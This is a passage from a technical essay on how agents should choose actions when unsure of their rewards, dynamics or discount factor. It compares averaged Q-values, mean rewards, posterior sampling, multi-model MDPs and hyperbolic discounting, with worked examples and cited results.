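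In another example, an agent stands with a wall to the south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. It adds up the $Q^*$ values for the three fruits. Going north brings one fruit closer but takes the agent further from the other two. Walking into the wall keeps all three at the same distance and scores $3\gamma^2$, compared with $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$ for going towards a fruit. If $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1, walking into the wall scores higher, so the agent does it forever.

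Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount factor $\gamma \le 1/(|\mathcal A|-1)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, rules out attractors in deterministic problems where no reward is negative and the agent can undo every move. For an agent with four moves, the limit is one third. There are also no attractors at any discount factor if no action is ever worse for any task than losing a turn, as with a scheduler whose every action advances some job and sets none back. Either condition guarantees that the agent will keep making progress, but not that its choices will be optimal.

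One experiment tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. Each position had its own learner, which estimated $Q^*$ for that position, and the agent chose actions by the sum of these estimates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent went to the centre of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple linear learner. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it was close to optimal, but only because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. A low discount factor changes the agent's objective and makes distant rewards so small that noise can hide them.

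There is a better repair. Instead of $Q^*$, each learner can estimate the value of the policy the whole agent will actually follow, which is to take the action with the highest total:

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big), \qquad \pi(s') = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j b_j Q_j(s',a').$$

Every hypothesis now uses the same continuation, so the gap disappears. The sum of these values satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for the mean reward, and Laroche and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal if every learner sees the full state. In Pac-Boy, each learner saw only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was still there. The agent was still nearly optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$, although it struggled to collect the last few fruits.

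### When the rules agree

The extra term shows when it is safe to average $Q^*$ values.

The two rules agree, apart from ties, when a single policy is optimal under every hypothesis. At each step, that policy's action has the highest $Q^*$ under every hypothesis, so it also has the highest average $Q^*$. The mean-reward rule selects the same policy.

The rules also agree if the hypotheses disagree only about the agent's current choice. If the gap is zero in every state the agent could reach afterwards, the extra term vanishes and $\tilde Q$ equals the mean-reward $Q^*$. This always holds at the last decision. The rules can still differ when the hypotheses agree about the current choice. In the fork, both hypotheses favour walking and disagree only at the last step, but that later disagreement makes the averaged-value rule choose the wrong action.

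As they do with the three buttons, the two rules choose the same action if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The overestimate may be large, but it is then the same for every action.

Finally, the excess may be too small to change the choice. Suppose the excess is at most $\varepsilon$ and one action beats all the others by more than $\varepsilon$ under either rule. The other rule must then choose the same action, because no score can shift by more than $\varepsilon$ relative to another. Someone who has already solved the problem under each hypothesis can check this condition from those solutions, without solving the mean-reward problem. In the fork, walking leads by 0.3 under the averaged-value rule, but its score could be too high by 0.45 or more, so the condition isn't met, and the rules do disagree. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a sure payoff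 of 0.4, both rules choose walking, although its lead under the mean-reward rule is only 0.05.

### Following one hypothesis at random

An agent might avoid combining incompatible continuations by averaging policies instead of values. The simplest way is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random and follows the optimal policy for it.

Sampling can never beat the mean-reward rule here, because its expected value is the average of what the separate policies earn under the mean reward, and none of them can earn more than the mean-reward policy. Sampling can be better or worse than the averaged-value rule, as this table of expected values shows for $\gamma = 0.9$.

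| | Mean-reward rule | Averaged-value rule | Sampling one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between a sure 0.6 and two gambles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The fork | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The junction, with the option to wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Sampling passes up the sure 0.6 even in the one-step choice, but it commits the agent to one plan, so the agent doesn't wait forever at the junction. But the agent has to keep its first sample. If it sampled again at every step, it would wander back and forth between two possible goals that were several steps away in opposite directions.

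Posterior sampling owes its good reputation to problems where the agent learns from the rewards it receives. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) proves that if the agent observes a reward after every action and the set of actions $\mathcal A$ is finite, its total Bayesian regret over $T$ periods grows no faster than $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\, T \log T}$. Its average regret per period therefore shrinks towards zero. An agent that observes nothing keeps the same posterior, so it loses 0.15 relative to the sure payoff every time it meets the fork.

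Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study the same kind of random mixture in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. Each teacher follows the optimal policy for their own noisy version of a common reward function, and the learner aims to do well under the common one. If the reward depends on $d$ features and the noise in each feature's weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, copying one randomly chosen teacher throughout loses, on average, at most an amount proportional to $d\sigma$. Adding more teachers doesn't remove this loss, because the mixture still includes some who follow poor policies.

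Noothigattu and colleagues also found that a learner who knows only the teachers' policies can't always do better. They construct a problem in which two different underlying rewards have different optimal policies but produce exactly the same mix of teachers, so the learner could not identify the correct reward even with infinitely many teachers. An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much, so reducing each hypothesis to its policy discards information needed to compute the mean reward. An agent that still has its reward hypotheses and their probabilities has no reason to discard that information.

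### Multiplying the policies

There is one setting where averaging policies does give the right answer for a single choice. Suppose the agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the reference policy. The best policy for reward $R_i$ then chooses at random, with probabilities

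$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{R_i(a)/\beta}}{Z_i},$$

where $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives a proof of this standard result, including that the optimum is unique. Putting the mean reward into the formula turns the sum in the exponent into a product:

$$\pi_{\text{mean}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\sum_i b_i R_i(a)/\beta} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(a)^{b_i}.$$

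The optimal policy for the mean reward is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the separate optimal policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

In the one-step choice between a sure 0.6 and two gambles, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy chooses all three options equally often. The geometric mean of the policies gives the sure option a probability of 58% and each gamble 21%. Sampling a hypothesis, which is equivalent to taking the ordinary average of the policies, gives the sure option only 1.8%. The geometric mean favours options that are acceptable under every hypothesis.

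*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the case with several steps, where the penalty applies in every state the agent visits. The optimal policy under each hypothesis has the same formula as before, but it uses $Q$ values, which include later rewards and penalties, in place of immediate rewards. Multiplying the policies therefore averages these $Q$ values. This is a softened version of the averaged-value rule and has the same error.

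In the fork, with the same $\beta$ and a reference policy that gives the two options in each state equal probability, the optimal policy under either hypothesis walks with probability 91.5%. The two policies are the same at the start, so any average of them, geometric or ordinary, also walks with probability 91.5%. The optimal policy for the mean reward walks with probability only 18%. The agent can't recover that figure from the two policies' action probabilities at the start, because they differ only at the junction.

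The missing information is in the constant used to rescale the geometric mean. In this softened problem, the gap at $s'$ is

$$g(s') = -\beta \log \sum_a \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s')^{b_i}.$$

The sum is 1 if the policies agree in $s'$ and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. In a one-step choice we can safely discard the sum after rescaling, but over several steps it measures how much the hypotheses conflict in a state the agent might enter. At the junction the sum is about 0.013 and the gap is about 0.43. Subtracting 0.9 times the gap from the averaged value of walking, 0.84, gives the correct value of 0.45.

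*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) proves that a correction of this kind recovers the optimal policy exactly in problems of any length. The correction at each step also accounts for later corrections. An agent can learn it from the same experience it uses to learn the separate policies, but this becomes much harder with more than two policies.

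Hunt and colleagues tested the corrected method on tasks that closely resemble the fork. Each of two tasks gave a reward of 1 at its own target and nothing at the other's, and both gave 0.75 at a shared target. When the two tasks are averaged, the shared target is worth 0.75 and the others 0.5. The tests were simulations of a grid world, a moving point, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Averaging the $Q$ values did poorly in every case. The corrected method found the shared target and matched or outperformed the alternatives.

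One alternative was generalised policy improvement, which scores each existing policy under the new reward and, at every step, takes the action with the highest score. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best existing policy. It chooses correctly in the fork, because both existing policies earn 0.45 after walking. But it failed to reach the shared target in the grid world, because neither existing policy would have continued towards it.

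Multiplication over several steps is exact when the problem is deterministic and has no discounting. The penalties then add up to a single KL penalty on the whole trajectory, so the agent can treat every complete plan as one option and take the geometric mean of the plans' probabilities. Rescaling at each step causes the error. The same issue affects text generation, where a response is a long series of choices. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines language models tuned for separate objectives, and its algorithm keeps several scored partial responses instead of committing to one word at a time.

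### How much averaging loses in practice

Averaging works well when the separate policies are compatible. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position. They averaged the $Q$ values to push it to the point with both positions. In three such tests, averaging did at least as well as training directly on the combined reward. The cylinder ended up 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from its goal on average, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for the directly trained policies.

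They also combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. On a real robot, the stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in 30% of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

Haarnoja and colleagues' theory explains these results. It bounds the loss in terms of the divergence between the separate policies, which is small if the policies agree or if one policy's goal doesn't depend on what matters for the other's. For example, a goal for horizontal position doesn't depend on vertical position. *Will it Blend?* (2018) similarly describes averaging as an approximate way to achieve two goals at once if the goals partly overlap. Rival hypotheses about a reward need not overlap at all, so success at combining compatible skills is weak evidence that averaging is safe under reward uncertainty.

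For hidden states, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares QMDP with planners that take the agent's ignorance into account. It tests them in a 20-room maze, with 2,000 simulated runs of 60 steps for each method. One of these planners started from the QMDP solution and repeatedly adjusted it to fit more realistic estimates of future reward. It controlled the robot better than QMDP, and the difference was clearest when both methods chose actions directly from their scores without looking a step ahead. Both methods use one linear function for each action, so the simplicity of QMDP's scores can't explain why it did worse. However, the robot receives observations, so the result doesn't isolate the error that arises when an agent learns nothing.

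Similarly, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008) say in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that, in large problems, acting on very rough value estimates such as QMDP's tends to hurt performance substantially. They recommend using such estimates to guide a search through possible future actions and observations instead. The search can correct optimistic estimates near the present, where they would affect the next action.

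Some evidence also favours averaging when exact values are hard to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small fruit-collecting game. With exact values, choosing actions by the optimal values would have collected the fruit much faster than choosing by the summed values. But the summed values were easier for the networks to learn, because they depend only on the distance to each fruit and not on the best order in which to collect them. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1, when attractors caused performance to fall sharply.

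## When rewards and dynamics are uncertain together, or rewards are never observed

If every hypothesis has the same dynamics, how often a policy visits each state is the same under all of them, so the agent only needs to average the rewards. But an agent may also be uncertain about the dynamics, and this uncertainty may be linked to its uncertainty about the rewards. The mean-reward theorem doesn't cover this case, and an agent that averages the rewards and the dynamics separately can choose the wrong action even when it makes only one decision.

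### A path that may lead nowhere

Suppose an agent can either take a sure reward of 0.4 or follow a path that may lead to a goal, with no discounting. Two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the path always reaches the goal, which is worth 1. Under the second, the path never reaches the goal, which would be worth 0 anyway. The path's expected reward is therefore 0.5, so the agent should take the path.

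An agent that averages rewards and dynamics separately gives the path a 0.5 probability of reaching the goal and the goal a mean reward of 0.5. It multiplies these to value the path at 0.25, so it takes the certain 0.4 instead. The 0.25 is too low because the goal's mean reward includes the 0 from hypothesis 2, under which the agent never reaches the goal.

The averaged-value rule gets this example right because it never combines the rewards of one hypothesis with the dynamics of another. It evaluates the path under each hypothesis separately and then averages the resulting values, 1 and 0. The rule still has the fault it showed in the fork.

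The error from separate averaging depends on how the two uncertainties are related:

| When is the goal worth 1? | True value of the path | Value from separate averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly when the path reaches it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half the time, whether or not the path reaches it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exactly when the path does not reach it | 0 | 0.25 |

In general, let $d_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency of a state and action under hypothesis $i$, and let $\bar d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be its average over the hypotheses. The expected value of a policy is then

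$$\sum_{s,a} \Big[\bar d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(d_i^{\pi}(s,a),\, R_i(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The covariance is positive if the agent tends to reach a state under the hypotheses that give that state a high reward, and negative if it tends to reach the state under the others. In the three rows of the table, the covariance is 0.25, 0 and −0.25. If the hypotheses share the same dynamics, the frequencies don't vary between them, so the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the mean-reward theorem.

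### When separate averaging is safe

It is not enough for the rewards to be independent of the dynamics, because the formula uses the average frequencies, which can differ from the frequencies that the average dynamics would produce.

Suppose the goal is certainly worth 1 but lies behind two doors, which are either both open or both locked, with equal probability. An agent that tries them reaches the goal half the time. But if it plans with the average dynamics, each door opens independently with probability 0.5, so it expects to reach the goal only a quarter of the time. It would again take a sure 0.4 over trying the doors, even though it knows the reward exactly.

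Repeated attempts cause the opposite error. If the agent can try one door three times, then under the average dynamics each attempt is an independent coin toss, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.875. The true probability is still 0.5, because a locked door stays locked. An agent planning with the average dynamics would turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.6 to try the door.

The probability of a sequence of states is a product of transition probabilities, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages if the factors are independent. Averaging rewards and transition probabilities separately is therefore safe over several steps under three assumptions. First, the transition probabilities for different states and actions are independent of each other. Second, the agent never uses the same uncertain transition twice, unless its probability is redrawn each time.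 Third, the reward for each state and action is independent of the transitions that lead there.

Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, describes a closely related assumption called rectangularity. Under it, learning a transition probability for one combination of state, action and time gives no information about the probabilities for any other. Planners who want protection against the worst case often adopt it because it makes their calculations manageable. Steimle points out that it can make planners too cautious, since they have to allow for every probability taking its worst value at once.

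If the rewards are independent of the dynamics but the transitions are linked to each other, the agent can still average the rewards. It must then evaluate each policy under every candidate for the dynamics:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}\big] = \sum_j P(T_j \mid D)\, V^{\pi}_{T_j,\bar R}.$$

For example, suppose the goal behind the two doors is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, whatever the state of the doors. The formula correctly gives 0.25, while separate averaging gives 0.125.

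### An effective reward that depends on the history

If the reward and the dynamics are linked, the transitions the agent observes are evidence about the reward. In the first example, an agent that arrives at the goal can conclude that hypothesis 1 is true and that the goal is worth 1. Multiplying this reward by the 0.5 probability of arriving gives the correct value of the path.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, defines a reward of this kind for agents that may never perceive the true one. Her example is someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa, and who will probably never see the result. The state of the world may itself be hidden. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to step $t$, which contains all its actions and observations. The effective reward is the expected true reward given that history:

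$$\hat R(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t) \mid h_t\big].$$

The average covers both the possible reward functions and the possible hidden states. It reduces to the posterior-mean reward if every hypothesis has the same dynamics, the agent can see the state, and the agent gets no evidence about the reward.

Replacing the true reward with the effective reward leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged. To see why, fix a policy and a step $t$. The policy chooses actions using only the history, so once we know the history, knowing the policy tells us nothing more about which hypothesis is true. The effective reward is therefore the same function of the history for every policy. Averaging it over all the histories the policy might produce gives

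$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(h_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t) \mid h_t\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t)\big].$$

This is the law of total expectation. Since it holds at every step, we can multiply both sides by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat R(h_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big].$$

The last step works for any fixed discount factor below 1, because $\gamma^t$ is the same under every hypothesis. The policy with the highest expected effective reward therefore also has the highest expected true reward, whether or not rewards and dynamics are linked.

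Planning is harder here because the effective reward, unlike the posterior-mean reward, can depend on everything that has happened, so the agent needs the recursion over beliefs. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need far more computation if it ignores the special form of the effective reward.

### A reward that leaves no evidence

The effective reward preserves the best expected value but not the average of the optimal values. Kosoy shows this with a three-state example. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 1/2, and the other two states, "good" and "bad", have rewards of 1 and 0. The agent has two actions, plus and minus. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one, and under the other, the reverse is true. The hypotheses are equally likely, and the agent makes the same observation whatever happens, so it never learns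 anything.

An agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The optimal value is therefore the same under both hypotheses:

$$\frac12 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The effective reward is always 1/2, because the agent never has any reason to think that one state is more likely than the other. The optimal value under the effective reward is therefore

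$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 9.5 and 5. Every policy available to the agent actually earns 5 on average. For example, always choosing plus earns 9.5 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other.

| Discount factor 0.9 | True reward | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of any policy | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the optimal values | 9.5 | 5 |
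| Bayesian regret of any policy | 4.5 | 0 |

Kosoy explains that after the change of reward, an agent that knows the true hypothesis still uses that knowledge to predict its observations, but each reward is only what an uninformed agent would expect. In the example, knowing the true hypothesis then gives the agent no advantage, so the regret disappears.

The change doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect whether the problem is learnable, meaning that a sufficiently patient agent can bring its average regret per step close to zero. The agent's true regret in this example is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives an average of $\gamma/2$ per step, which approaches 1/2 as the agent becomes more patient. The problem is therefore unlearnable, even though the agent knows the reward of each state and can undo any mistake. If we used the effective reward instead,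 the agent would seem to have nothing left to learn.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

The example is difficult because no experiment can distinguish the good state from the bad one. Kosoy compares caring about the difference to caring about a being whose existence has no observable effects. She responds by restricting which rewards an agent can have, so that states with the same observable consequences always have the same reward.

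Kosoy defines an instrumental state by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, for every way it might act. The good and bad states of the example are the same instrumental state, so they could no longer have rewards of 1 and 0. She also requires the reward of a mixture to be the average of the rewards of its parts, because no experiment can distinguish a fifty-fifty mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them, and the lottery's expected reward is that average. The reward must also be a continuous function of the instrumental state.

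Kosoy proves that these instrumental rewards are exactly the ones that some experiment can estimate. For each such reward function, there is a procedure that is certain to finish and a bounded score for its result. The score from a single run may be a poor estimate, but the expected score equals the reward of the state in which the procedure began.

The experiment may also destroy the thing it measures. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the paperclips, so the agent has to look occasionally to learn which levers work and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

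In another example of linked rewards and dynamics, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The answer determines both how the balls behave in an experiment and which sorting earns a reward, so the robot can learn about the reward by experimenting on the balls.

For problems like the sorting task, Kosoy proves that some policy's average regret per step shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The bound is proportional to

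$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}},$$

with a constant that grows with the time needed for the experiment and the complexity of the possible reward functions. When the agent can perceive its rewards, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root, so it shrinks faster. Moving from $\gamma = 0.99$ to $\gamma = 0.9999$ divides the cube-root expression by about 3.7 and the square-root one by about 7.1. The policy in Kosoy's proof alternates between ordinary episodes, in which it uses posterior sampling, and runs of the experiment.

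The result requires that no mistake be irreversible and that the experiment have a limited expected length. It also excludes some goals that seem reasonable. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that may have to sacrifice itself to save someone. Once destroyed, the robot observes nothing, so the states in which the person survives and those in which the person dies become the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Kosoy notes that an agent can have such goals if we ask only for the Bayes-optimal policy and give up the guarantee of learning. Someone choosing a policy from fixed beliefs doesn't need that guarantee, and the effective reward is enough for them.

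### Planning for several models at once

Operations researchers have studied the problem of finding one policy that does well on average when both the rewards and the dynamics may vary. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2019), in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, were thinking of medicine, where published studies often disagree about a patient's risks. A multi-model MDP is a list of ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. Each model $m$ has its own rewards and transition probabilities and a weight $\lambda_m$, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest weighted value,

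$$W(\pi) = \sum_m \lambda_m V_m^{\pi}.$$

If the weights are probabilities, this is the expected value of the policy. A simpler alternative, the mean value problem, averages the rewards and the transition probabilities separately and solves the resulting MDP. The loss from doing so is the value of the stochastic solution (VSS). In the path example, the best weighted value is 0.5 and an agent that plans with the averaged model earns 0.4, so the VSS is 0.1. An agent that knew the true model would earn 0.7 on average, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.2.

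In her dissertation, Steimle distinguishes between adaptive policies, which may use the whole history, and non-adaptive ones, which use only the current state and time. Her example has two models that lead the agent through different rooms to the same final room, where the correct action depends on the model. An agent that remembers its route always earns 1. An agent that sees only the final room earns the larger of the two models' weights, or 0.5 if they are equal. The best adaptive policy is the Bayes-optimal policy. Steimle concentrates on non-adaptive policies because doctors can turn them into simple guidelines based on a patient's current condition.

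Both versions are much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. Finding the best non-adaptive policy is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Steimle, who credits the first proof to Le Tallec, shows this by translating a logic puzzle into a multi-model MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or not B or C".

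Each clause becomes a model, and each variable becomes a state in which the agent chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the model's clause, the problem ends at no cost. Otherwise the agent moves to the next variable, and it incurs a cost of 1 if it runs out of variables. A policy that avoids the cost in every model must therefore satisfy every clause. The costs are the same in all models, so the difficulty comes entirely from the dynamics.

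Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) note that the problem is also NP-hard when there is no final step. Finding the best adaptive policy is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder still.

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, developed an exact method that starts from the average of the optimal values, where each model can have its own policy. The method then adds requirements one at a time, each making the policies use the same action in a particular state at a particular time. After each addition, it recalculates the average, which is an upper bound on the average value of any single policy that meets the requirements. If the bound is below the value of a policy already found, the method stops searching that branch.

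On 480 machine-maintenance test problems, each with a five-minute limit, this method came within 1% of the optimum in 409 cases. Two methods based on standard integer programming did so in only 50. Small problems could still be difficult. With four states, four actions, eight steps and 20 very different models, the best policy was on average 14.6% away from the upper bound when the search ended.

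### How much the averaged model loses

The available experiments vary the dynamics but keep the rewards the same in every model. They therefore measure the loss from averaging linked transitions, as with the two doors, but not the further loss when rewards and dynamics are linked.

In the maintenance problems, Steimle and colleagues drew each model's transition probabilities at random around a common average and varied their spread. The averaged model was nearly optimal when the models were similar, and its loss tended to grow as they diverged. The EVPI could be considerable even for fairly similar models. An agent may therefore gain a lot by learning the true model even when planning better without it would gain little. The researchers caution that these patterns may depend on the maintenance problem they used.

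Steimle also tested the averaged model on randomly generated problems, where it lost 3.5% of the best non-adaptive value on average and 51.9% in the worst case. The worst-case figure warrants some caution because the rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and with four actions, even choosing at random should typically lose only about 40%.

On the same problems, an approximate method called Weight-Select-Update lost less than 0.01% on average and at most 1%. It works backwards from the last decision. In each state it selects the action with the highest weighted value, then uses that action to update the state's value in every model. All the models are therefore evaluated with the same later actions, which avoids the error in the averaged-value rule.

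But Weight-Select-Update always uses the original weights, even though reaching a state can be evidence about which model is true. Suppose the agent can reach a junction only under model 1, which has a weight of 0.4. Turning left there gives a reward of 1 under model 1, and turning right would give a reward of 1 under model 2. The method selects right because model 2 has the higher weight, so an agent that reaches the junction gets no reward. An agent that updated the weights on arrival would turn left, giving the route an expected reward of 0.4.

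Adaptive policies, which remember the whole history, did little better than non-adaptive ones in Steimle's tests. In 120 very small problems, the best adaptive policy was less than 0.1% better than the best non-adaptive one on average, and less than 2% better in every case. In 2,800 larger problems, the best non-adaptive policy fell below the average of the optimal values by a mean of 0.46% and at most 5.01%, so an adaptive policy could not have gained more than this.

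Steimle's case study is about when people with type 2 diabetes should start taking drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol. The drugs lower the risk of heart disease and stroke but have side effects. Two standard risk models, one from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) and one from the Framingham Heart Study, give conflicting estimates of these risks. The decision problem has 4,099 states, 64 actions and 20 yearly decisions starting at age 54. The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count time with side effects as worth slightly less than time without them.

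The table shows the QALYs gained per 1,000 people, compared with never starting treatment. The averages give the two risk models equal weight.

| Policy | Men, ACC/AHA | Men, Framingham | Men, average | Women, ACC/AHA | Women, Framingham | Women, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for ACC/AHA | 695.9 | 1,788.9 | 1,242.4 | 205.2 | 1,401.1 | 803.1 |
| Optimal for Framingham | 561.5 | 1,880.5 | 1,221.0 | −155.3 | 1,670.4 | 757.5 |
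| Weight-Select-Update | 679.3 | 1,841.4 | 1,260.4 | 147.9 | 1,464.1 | 806.0 |

(The dissertation prints 1,211.0 for the Framingham policy's average for men, but the two figures it comes from average 1,221.0.)

If the ACC/AHA model is correct, women would be worse off under the Framingham policy than with no treatment, because many would take drugs that did them little good. Weight-Select-Update had the best average for both sexes. However, it gained only 2.9 more QALYs per 1,000 women than the ACC/AHA policy, and was only slightly better than the policy from the averaged model.

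Research to find out which risk model is correct could be far more valuable than a better way of averaging the two, especially for women. The Weight-Select-Update policy falls short of the average of the optimal values by 27.9 QALYs per 1,000 men and 131.8 per 1,000 women. These figures are upper limits on the EVPI, because the best policy may do better than Weight-Select-Update.

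## When the discount factor is itself uncertain

Every hypothesis so far has used the same discount factor, but an agent may be unsure of that too. A robot may not know how patient its operator is, or how likely it is to break down before it can collect a later reward. Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards, and its hypotheses differ only in the discount factor. It then has no differing rewards to average, but averaging before maximising can still lead to different actions than maximising before averaging.

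### Averaging the weights instead of the factor

A discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$. Let $b_i$ be the probability that the correct factor is $\gamma_i$, and let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$. The expected value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is then

$$\sum_i b_i \sum_t \gamma_i^t\, \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid \pi] = \sum_t d(t)\, \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid \pi], \qquad d(t) = \sum_i b_i \gamma_i^t.$$

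This repeats the proof of the mean-reward theorem, with discount weights in place of rewards. The agent can replace the uncertain discount factor with a single list of average weights and look for the policy that does best under them.

An agent cannot replace an uncertain discount factor with its average, because raising the average to a power gives a different result from averaging the powers. If 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, the average factor is 0.7. A reward ten steps away should have a weight of $(0.5^{10} + 0.9^{10})/2$, or about 0.175, but the average factor gives it a weight of $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028.

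| Delay in steps | Average weight | Average factor raised to that power | Average weight one step later, as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.168 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.028 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

At ten steps, the factor 0.5 contributes only 0.0005 to the average weight, and almost all of the weight comes from 0.9. The average weight therefore falls by 30% over the first step but by only about 10% per step later on, a pattern that no constant discount factor produces.

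If the rewards are uncertain too, the agent has to average the product $\gamma_i^t R_i$. Suppose the reward ten steps away is 1 if the factor is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.5. Its correct contribution is half of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.174. Averaging the weight and the reward separately gives 0.087. This is the same mistake as averaging rewards and dynamics separately when they are linked.

### An unknown hazard rate

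One reason to discount a later reward is that something may go wrong before it arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor defaulting and a rival raiding an animal's food store. If the hazard rate $\lambda$ is constant, the probability of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so an agent that knows $\lambda$ should use a constant discount factor of $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$.

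In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out how an agent should discount if the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce his derivation. Suppose the agent's prior over $\lambda$ is an exponential distribution with mean $k$, so that small hazard rates are more likely than large ones. Averaging the probability of survival over this prior gives

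$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k} e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(1/k + t)}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

Discounting by $1/(1+kt)$ is called hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which it describes the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than a constant discount factor does.

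If the agent is certain that the hazard rate is 0.1, a reward has a weight of 0.37 at a delay of 10 and 0.00005 at a delay of 100. If the agent instead has an exponential prior over the hazard rate with a mean of 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.09. The difference comes from the small hazard rates, which contribute most of the average at long delays. Other priors give different curves, such as $(1 - e^{-kt})/(kt)$ at delay $t$ for a uniform prior between 0 and $k$.

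The exponential prior makes small hazard rates so likely that an endless stream of equal rewards has an infinite expected value. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses a gamma prior, which weights a reward at time $t$ by $(1+t/\beta)^{-\alpha}$. The exponential prior is the special case $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1 and rewards are bounded, the expected value is finite. Fedus and colleagues avoid infinite values by considering only tasks that end.

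### Two discount factors and a later choice

Suppose again that the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The agent can take a reward of 0.9 now, which ends the problem, or continue. If it continues, at step 1 it chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2.5 at step 5. The table gives the value of each plan from the start.

| | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
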